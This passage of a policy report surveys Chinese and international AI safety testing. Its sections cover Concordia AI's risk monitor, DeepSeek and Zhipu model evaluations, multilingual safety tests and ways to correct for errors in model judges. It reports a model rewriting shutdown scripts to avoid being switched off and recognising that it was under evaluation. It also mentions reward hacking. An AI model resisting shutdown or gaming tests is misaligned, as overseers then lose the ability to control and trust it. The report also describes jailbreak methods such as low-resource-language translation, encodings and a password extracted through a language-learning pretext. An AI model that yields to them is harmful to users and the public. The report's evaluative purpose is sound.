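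The evidence on what China did that week is thin. Bot Mutiny lists China, along with Iran and European and NATO states, among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. This does not establish that China wanted a binding protocol, because the same summary lists Britain, France and Germany, all European members of NATO, among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Løvold does not mention China and blames Russia and the United States for the outcome. The diplomats in the Guardian's account, however, considered the Americans more cooperative than the Russians.

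China did not have to decide in Geneva whether conditions were ripe, because Russia had already refused to negotiate. It will have to be more specific once governments start drafting the instrument. If its diplomats still insist that a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban will have little effect on the weapons that armies are now building. The ban would cover some weapons that armies might want to use if China's diplomats accept that it should apply to any lethal weapon that people cannot stop.

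## Who tests frontier models in China and what they have found

China's testers of frontier models work for a regulator, several state-backed research bodies, the AI companies themselves and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. None of these organisations fully matches the role of Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities on behalf of their governments.

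### A coalition that speaks for China abroad

The leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and present it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Chinese experts attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and Britain and the United States then set up their institutes. Some well-connected Chinese policy advisers wanted a body that could talk to those institutes and also suit domestic politics. CnAISDA's leading figures include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing.

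The body's name reflects its fit with domestic politics. The English version puts safety before development, while the Chinese version (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first and calls the body a research network.

CnAISDA's members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, whose address and phone number it uses. Two research bodies under the industry ministry are also members. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs its own tests, while the China Center for Information Industry Development has little record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor association, or represent industry's interests.

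Forming a coalition let the government avoid choosing one of these institutions over the others and join international discussions without placing new duties on Chinese developers. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that CnAISDA would test models itself. That July, according to Concordia AI, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, which fits its role as a representative body. A foreign institute wanting to compare test results would have to work with one of the members, though CnAISDA could make the introduction and give the project political cover.

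Graylin, Triolo and colleagues attended the same conference a year later. Their report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), describes a growing division of labour among these bodies. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the technical infrastructure, including OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Tsinghua and Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing work more on which risks to test for and why. Triolo, who wrote that part, thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute.

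He may be right, but dividing the work does not give anyone the right to see a model. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own frontier models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo also finds little public evidence that the lab can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that a bad result would automatically affect the regulator's decision.

### Compulsory tests and voluntary ones

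Unlike the laboratory, the Chinese authorities have access to training data and model parameters. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that China's AI rules grant this access, which is more than most foreign evaluators get from a closed model.

The CAC uses this power mainly to check content, as its question bank on 31 risks shows. According to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For frontier risks, the rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government. Testing for the dangers that interest foreign institutes is therefore left mostly to bodies without the CAC's legal access.

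CAICT has run the most regular of the voluntary programmes since April 2024. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The 2026 round includes coding models, smartphones with AI functions and platforms for developing models. CAICT finds participants through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the association behind the safety pledge that seventeen companies signed in December 2024. Both the pledge and the tests are voluntary, so a company can choose not to submit a model it has doubts about.

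Chinese testers have given some domestic models poor safety ratings. In July 2025, CAICT rated the risk of fifteen models from three companies: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It put one in its safest category, "controllable" risk, and rated three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. A state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI.

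ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its findings. They would be more useful if CAICT named the models. For example, CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to induce it. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Without the model's name and the starting rate, nobody outside CAICT can repeat the test or tell how serious the problem is.

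CAICT's research also shows how Chinese testing mixes politics with engineering. With Ant Group, a financial technology company, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content risk. The same research report describes a flaw that Peking University researchers found in R1, in which a harmless phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree made the model reason endlessly. The first finding would be of little use to American testers, but the second would matter to any company that hosts the model, since endless reasoning uses up computing power.

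### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI instead names models and tracks them over time. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025, covering models from fifteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform monitors four kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The table gives some of the first results, as reported in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

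| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score up from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software weaknesses | Top score up from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag exercises | Top score up from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in biological protocols | Four models better than human experts |
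| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) | 40% of models above 80 points; 20% below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models above 80 points; 30% of models below 50 |

Concordia turns results like these into a capability score and a safety score for each model, then combines them in a risk index that rises with dangerous ability and falls with good safeguards. If, for illustration, the index were capability × (100 − safety) / 100, a strong model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 90 would get 8, while a weaker model with scores of 50 and 40 would get 30. This is how OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models could have consistently low risk indices even though they were among the most capable.

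The approach works less well for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. If somebody removed the safeguards from the strong model in the example and its safety score fell to 10, its index would rise from 8 to 72. The capability score may therefore be a better guide than the index to the risk from open-weight models.

Over the year to the first report, the highest index recorded rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. These figures describe the riskiest model to date, not the typical one, and a record high can never fall. Trends for individual model families were more mixed, and the developer's nationality was a poor predictor of them. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then declined. Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply in loss of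 control, and Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk.

Concordia AI reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests once they know what those requests look like. Loss of control concerns what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, so there is no request to refuse. It is also harder to measure. In its first report, Concordia used honesty as a proxy and early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities and intentions. Honesty is an imperfect proxy, since an honest model could still resist shutdown.

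Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026 and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had found increases of only 17% to 50%. New models probably explain much of the difference, since those released that summer were far better at hacking than their predecessors. But the new version of the platform may also have contributed, because a change in tests or scoring can move an index as much as a change in models can. Crossing the threshold has no legal consequences, because Concordia has no authority over any developer.

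Concordia is nevertheless a plausible partner for a foreign institute. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that Concordia staff briefed technical employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. The European Union's AI Office had also included Concordia among twenty organisations at a workshop on requirements for outside evaluators.

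### DeepSeek pays for an outside test

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model by a Chinese evaluator is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment. It had reportedly kept the results of its own frontier-risk tests private. According to the assessment, Concordia's staff designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on them.

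Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The new model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested. It could help find and exploit software weaknesses, but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. In biology, it beat human baselines on selected benchmarks and could help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It was worse than its predecessor at covertly manipulating people, because its attempts were easier to spot.

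The model's safeguards were better than its predecessor's, but jailbreaks that testers adapted to its responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails (extra protections around the model) improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, the model did at least as well as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them.

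The shutdown test is the closest to the scenarios in TC260's Framework. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off, and with guardrails it did so in 12%. Even 12% is high for a shutdown mechanism that an operator relies on. If each case were independent, a model with that rate would have about a 72% chance of interfering at least once in ten shutdown attempts.

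That calculation depends on the model behaving in the test as it would in real use, which it may not do. Concordia warns that the model often recognised that it was being evaluated, particularly in the shutdown test. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scenario as a puzzle and do things it would not do in real use. The test could therefore understate or overstate the model's real misbehaviour, and a repeat by another institute would have the same problem unless it used more realistic scenarios.

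Concordia's access was also limited. Its staff sent the model questions and tasks through DeepSeek's interface and could not examine the model's inner workings. This is reasonable for judging a hosted service, but it falls short of the worst-case testing that Tse and colleagues, some of them at Concordia, want for open-weight models. The results for DeepSeek's model without guardrails come closer to this but probably understate the worst case.

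Concordia's independence may also be in doubt because it takes money from the company it tests. Accountants are likewise paid by the companies they audit, and the terms Concordia negotiated are sensible. The findings are unflattering enough to suggest that the terms worked. A test of Zhipu would raise stronger doubts, because Concordia wrote its open-weight framework with that company.

### What the other companies publish

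SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and nine of those had a result at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

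The count makes Chinese practice look somewhat worse than it is. An average of 95 releases per company must include many small or specialised variants, which need less testing than a flagship model. Companies may also have run tests they did not publish. A count of flagship models alone would be more informative. Still, nine results at launch in almost six years is very few.

Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai argued that American chip controls leave laboratories short of computing power, so they cut back on testing. Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Chip controls could plausibly limit new tests that need a lot of computing power, but they don't explain why a company would withhold existing results, since publishing them takes almost none.

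The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, grades AI companies largely on what they disclose. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic came first with a C+, while DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral got Fs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek's F is therefore weak evidence about how its models behave, and it predates the company's decision to commission Concordia's test.

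In the autumn of 2026, ByteDance set up a new safety department and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence, according to Concordia AI. DeepSeek has described how it deals with reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Alibaba has kept certain models more closed than its rivals have, but leaders of other laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that this was a business decision.

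### Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu went furthest. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and a Tencent laboratory. They used the model to find 2,436 verified weaknesses in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). More than 1,000 were medium to high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software weaknesses, the model scored 84.5%, just above the 83.8% Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored on its debut.

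iFeng's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026) reported that Zhipu opened GLM-5.3 to customers through its own servers on 19 August and said it would publish the weights on Friday of the following week. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quoted an AI governance researcher at Concordia who believed Zhipu was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

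The delay set a useful precedent, but the weights were due to be released only nine days after hosted access began. Vetted partners had the model earlier, which gave some defenders a head start. For everyone else, nine days is little time to fix a thousand serious flaws and install the fixes on people's machines.

Publishing the weights also removed much of the model's protection. Zhipu had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but a downloaded copy keeps only the model's training to refuse malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had given only selected defenders access to its own first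 model with similar abilities.

Their employer benefits from the comparison. Their result is still credible, because they acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders too, and Concordia found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's model. Tse and colleagues cite the same release as an example of good practice. The two views are compatible, because Zhipu took more care than Chinese developers had before but still gave attackers a powerful model with safeguards that they could easily get around.

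### What government testers abroad found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute in the Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025. Open weights make this possible without any agreement with the developer. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that year, CAISI found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and criticised their censorship. In November 2025, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

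The gap had narrowed by the following summer. CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, matched the overall ability of an American model from six months earlier and the cyber ability of one from four months earlier. Its safeguards let it help write cyberattack code, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did. But CAISI reported that, compared with other Chinese open-weight models, it appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an agent work for an attacker.

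Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software weaknesses into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of V8, the engine that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive operations without objecting.

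Zhipu, a Beijing developer, reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. This is consistent with the joint British and American score of 24% for GLM-5.2. The company and the two governments seem to have measured roughly the same thing with the same test. They did not arrange this, and their settings may have differed, but it is a better sign for joint evaluation than most diplomatic statements.

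Foreign and Chinese testers also agree on the broader findings that most Chinese models are behind the American frontier in dangerous abilities, that they are catching up, and that their safeguards against misuse are often weak. They disagree more about what follows from these findings.

### Safety tests by a rival

Remler's report for CNAS argues for treating Chinese AI as a threat to American national security. It covers seven developers and considers military and cyber risks alongside censorship, espionage and economic dominance. Remler says the gravest dangers come from the political system behind the models, because the law requires Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services. He notes that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release.

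In September, the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* published a translation of the report with an introduction warning readers to approach it critically. The editors see the report's various "security threats" as a way to lobby the American state for the familiar policy of suppressing China. They suspect that American hawks are really worried that Chinese models are good, cheap and popular abroad.

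The editors have a point that the complaints extend beyond safety. CAISI put cost and adoption among the main findings of its DeepSeek evaluation, though a model's price and market share have no bearing on whether it is safe. Remler counts Chinese "industrial dominance" as a risk in itself. He also recommends a classified programme of adversarial testing, but Chinese developers would presumably never see the results and so could not use them to fix their models. His headline figure is that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is alarming but incomplete without the underlying rates, which could be 6% and 0.5%, or 60% and 5%.

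But CAISI's measurements can be accurate even if it has a rival's motives. It reported results that favoured Zhipu, which would be unexpected in a propaganda exercise. In the Kimi K3 test, the two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to compare the models' abilities. Concordia AI, a Chinese evaluator working for a Chinese company, then also found that DeepSeek's model was easy to jailbreak and behind the frontier, which suggests that American testers did not invent these weaknesses.

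Remler argues that analysts should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if another model is better. Applied consistently, this standard would also cover American models, and it could help separate safety from rivalry. For example, the Chinese edition of his report says DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test where people averaged 22.6%. That result would worry a health ministry in any country, whoever built the model.

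His proposed three-day deadline would be harder to reconcile with good testing. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish the assessment. Three days might be enough to run standard benchmarks, but probably not to check, as Concordia did for DeepSeek, whether the model had recognised the tests or cheated on them.

Chinese developers also have to consider how others will use their test results. According to Maxwell, in November 2026 the Trump administration was weighing new disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. A developer that gave CAISI early access could be supplying evidence for restrictions on its own product. A Chinese evaluator with credibility abroad is a safer choice, although American officials could also cite its findings.

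## Comparing safety results across languages

The language of the test questions can change the result when testers compare a Chinese model with an American one. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the same 200 unsafe requests in English and eleven other languages. The model refused 97.5% of them in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. An institute that tested only in English would have missed most of these failures. A joint evaluation therefore needs prompts in the languages of all its members and a way to tell whether a difference between two languages comes from the model, the translation or the grading.

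### Why safeguards weaken outside English

A model first learns from an enormous amount of text in many languages, and the developer then uses a much smaller set of examples to train it to refuse dangerous requests. If most of those examples are in English, the model may know enough Swahili to explain how to forge a cheque without having learned to refuse that request in Swahili. *S-Eval* (2024), which presents a safety test set in Chinese and English, suggests a similar explanation. It also covers languages such as Korean, Bengali and Swahili, and reports that models were less safe in languages with less available text.

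People can exploit this weakness by translating a request. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a study of refusals in Somali, cites earlier work in which translations into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards. Mixing languages within a request can also affect refusals. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split each harmful request into what the user wanted (such as "write a script") and the harmful act itself, then translated one or both parts from English into Chinese or Spanish. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate changed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part was in Spanish, while GPT-5.4-mini's hardly changed.

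Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. Someone who asks in Telugu, a language of southern India, for help with a crime may get an answer too garbled to use, and a grader would probably have to mark it harmless. If the next version writes better Telugu, its safety score could fall even though the developer has not weakened any safeguard.

The gap varies widely between models. In the study that included Turkish, a second model refused unsafe requests about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single score that combined unsafe answers with refusals of harmless requests would hide the difference between this model and Llama.

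Some newer models show much smaller differences between languages. *Section 8*, an outside digest of Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences in how the model handled direct requests across seven languages, including Mandarin. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions, GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), however, still found lower refusal rates for unsafe requests in ten African languages than for their English translations.

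Some Chinese models could be less safe in English than in Chinese, because their developers have to satisfy a regulator that works in Chinese. An American institute testing in English might then find more faults than a Chinese institute testing in Chinese, even if neither made a mistake.

### Ten languages in one exercise

Nine members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, tried to solve these problems together in 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* and say Singapore led it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also names Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders.

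The organisers started with 699 English prompts from existing test sets. Of these, 251 tried to jailbreak the model or covertly insert contrary instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. Another 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, such as money laundering. The set also included harmless prompts to identify models that are safe only because they refuse everything, which would make them useless.

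The institutes then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. They used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Translators had to leave personal names, computer code and ciphers unchanged, which kept the versions comparable but made some of them unnatural. For example, a Farsi prompt containing an English name mixes right-to-left and left-to-right scripts, and a model may have trouble with the mixture rather than the request.

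Literal translation also causes legal problems. Canada's institute wrote the Cantonese prompts in the Hong Kong dialect but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test for copyright violation concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem's Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, so helping the user was legal. To adapt an American prompt about tax evasion for use in Beijing, a translator would have to replace the tax form, the bank and the law while keeping the request equally harmful and difficult. Each change would make it less certain that the two versions test the same thing.

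Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and reported the results as Model A and Model B without saying which was which. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups. A third model graded every answer, and native speakers then checked its grades. Where the two differed, the results used the native speakers' grades.

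Across all languages, people found 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. "Acceptable" meant safe and relevant, whether or not the model had refused. Results in most other languages, including Mandarin, were slightly worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, English results were about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B.

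Refusal rates were harder to interpret. On Mandarin prompts from AILuminate, a test set by the industry consortium MLCommons, one model refused 44% and the other 23%. On Mandarin prompts from a Japanese test set, they refused 73% and 58%. In French, both models refused about 60% of prompts overall. But a model can respond safely without refusing, for instance by explaining where to buy a film instead of how to pirate it. People judged more than 80% of the French answers that weren't refusals to be acceptable. Models also refused less directly in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, where a blunt "no" can seem rude. If two institutes compared only refusal rates, they could mistake safe or politely indirect answers for weak safeguards.

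Another problem with the Cantonese results is that the models rarely answered in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. Its Cantonese score therefore mostly reflects how it behaves when it answers Cantonese questions in other languages. The score is still useful because real users would get the same replies, but it provides little evidence about safety in written Cantonese.

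Vij and colleagues call their findings only indicative. They ran most of the tests once, few people graded each language, and neither model was at the frontier. The method is more valuable than the findings. The prompts are public, so a Chinese institute could run the whole test now and compare its results. But developers can train their models on published prompts, so a long-running programme would need to keep some prompts secret.

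The network's next exercise tested agents with simulated tools instead of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages including Mandarin. Testers failed an agent that carried out even part of a malicious task. They also failed one that refused a harmless task because somebody had hidden a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. The safe response was to ignore the instruction and finish the task, so an overcautious agent could not get a perfect score. Testers translated parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks, and the code took more discussion.

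### What people and model judges disagree about

Testers use model judges because having people read thousands of answers in ten languages is expensive. In the 2025 exercise, the model judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. The rate was 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

These disagreement rates are worse than they look. People found about 85% of Model A's answers acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. Overall disagreement therefore doesn't show whether a judge catches the dangerous answers. The most common error in the exercise was to accept a dangerous answer because it began with a warning that something was illegal, even though it then explained how to do it. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals unless they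 came at the start.

Human grading is an imperfect standard because graders can disagree. When a model repeated a secret password by accident, the Chinese grader counted the attack as successful and the English grader did not. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers rather than to the graders' opinions.

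Other studies also find that model judges are inconsistent across languages. A common measure is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the most consistent judge, GPT-4o, reached only 0.54 at best when it gave yes-or-no verdicts on the same content in several languages. One study reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that agreement between model judges and people averaged 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time, and was significantly lower for two South Asian languages, Bengali and Odia. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out, so consistency alone would not be enough.

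The reliability of model judges also depends on what they are asked to judge. Zhou and colleagues had people check 185 answers, and two model judges' ratings matched the human ratings more closely on whether a model had refused than on whether it had given harmful help. Refusals are easier to recognise, but a joint evaluation most needs to measure harmful help.

### Correcting for the judge

If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct for it. They need two numbers for each language. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The corrected rate of harmful answers is then:

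Corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this formula from a 1978 method for imperfect screening tests.

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute test one model with 500 prompts in English and the same 500 in Chinese, using a judge that is worse at recognising harmful answers in Chinese. If the judge flags 70 answers (14%) in each language, the model will look equally safe in both, even though it probably gave more harmful answers in Chinese.

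| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, out of 500 | 70 (14%) | 70 (14%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Corrected rate of harmful answers | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| 95% margin if the judge's error rates are known exactly | ±3.5 points | ±4.8 points |
| 95% margin if people estimated them from 200 answers | ±4.9 points | ±6.6 points |

Working backwards confirms the Chinese figure. If 19% of the 500 answers are harmful, that is 95 answers, of which the judge catches 65%, or about 62. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 405 harmless answers, or about 8. These add up to the 70 flags that the institutes saw. The model gives harmful answers about 1.5 times as often in Chinese as in English, but the raw scores do not show this difference at all.

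The two bottom rows show the sampling error. Another 500 prompts would produce a slightly different number of flags, and dividing by a number smaller than one enlarges this uncertainty. The institutes also have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have graded, known as a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines these sources of error:

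Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n the number of answers tested, r the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless answers, 100 of each in the example. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The corrected rates differ by 6.4 points, with a margin of ±8.2 points, so the true difference could be zero. This margin includes the uncertainty from estimating the judge's error rates with the calibration set. If the institutes knew those rates exactly, and the results in the two languages were independent, the margin would be ±6.0 points, just small enough to conclude that the model is less safe in Chinese. Using 2,000 answers and a calibration set of 800 in each language would reduce the margin from ±8.2 to about ±4.1 points,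 and the institutes could then be fairly confident of the difference.

The extra answers are easy to generate, but grading them by hand takes a lot of work. If 12.6% of English answers are harmful, people would have to read about 800 randomly chosen answers to find 100 harmful ones, which is more work than grading the original 500 themselves. The correction saves labour only if the institutes collect harmful answers some other way, such as from models with weak safeguards, or reuse the same calibration for many models. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of harmful and harmless answers from the test. Reuse requires a stronger assumption, that the judge makes the same errors on every model, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. This assumption would fail for a model that often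 puts a warning before its harmful advice, because the judge would miss more of its harmful answers than the calibration predicted.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the institutes would divide by 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed rate would become a ten-point error in the corrected rate. They would do better to find another judge or have people grade the answers.

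### Chinese teams in Singapore

Chinese institutions did not take part in the network's exercises, but they have joined two regional red-teaming challenges run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Both were held in English and in regional languages.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the first challenge, held in late 2024. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the Chinese partner, alongside institutions from eight other countries. In the part held in Singapore, 54 participants looked for cultural bias in four models, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Meta's Llama. Of their 1,335 successful attacks, 69.4% were in regional languages. This suggests that safeguards were weaker in those languages, but IMDA cautions that the participants' language skills also influenced the figure.

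Each country's experts first named the biases that worried them most. The Chinese team chose gender, national identity and geography, while Singapore's chose race, religion and social class. A common test set for bias would therefore have to include many concerns that matter to only some users, or omit most of those concerns.

In January 2026 Concordia AI represented China in the second challenge, which had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated applications, each with a secret that participants had to extract in English and again in their own language. The organisers scored attempts by checking whether participants had obtained the secret, so they did not need a model judge or agreement on politics or what counts as bias.

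Attacks that used unusual spellings or encodings succeeded 21.59% of the time in English and 52.54% in regional languages. Attacks that relied on politeness, authority or social custom succeeded more often in English (37.56%) than in regional languages (26.26%), so which was more vulnerable depended on the method. In one case, a user asked an application for hints in English, and it gave some without revealing its password. The application did reveal its password when a user wrote in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, claimed to be learning it, and asked to be taught the word that solved the level. Participants from Vietnam found that tricks that worked in Vietnamese worked much less well in Malay. An application's test results in Mandarin may therefore be a poor guide to its results in other languages.

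Two of the network's members, the French and South Korean institutes, attended as observers, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Japan's institute competed. A Chinese evaluator and several Western-aligned safety institutes have therefore already worked in the same room on the same test. The test followed Singapore's rules and used models from Google and Singapore, and no participant had to hand over a Chinese model or American secrets.

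### Test sets in Chinese

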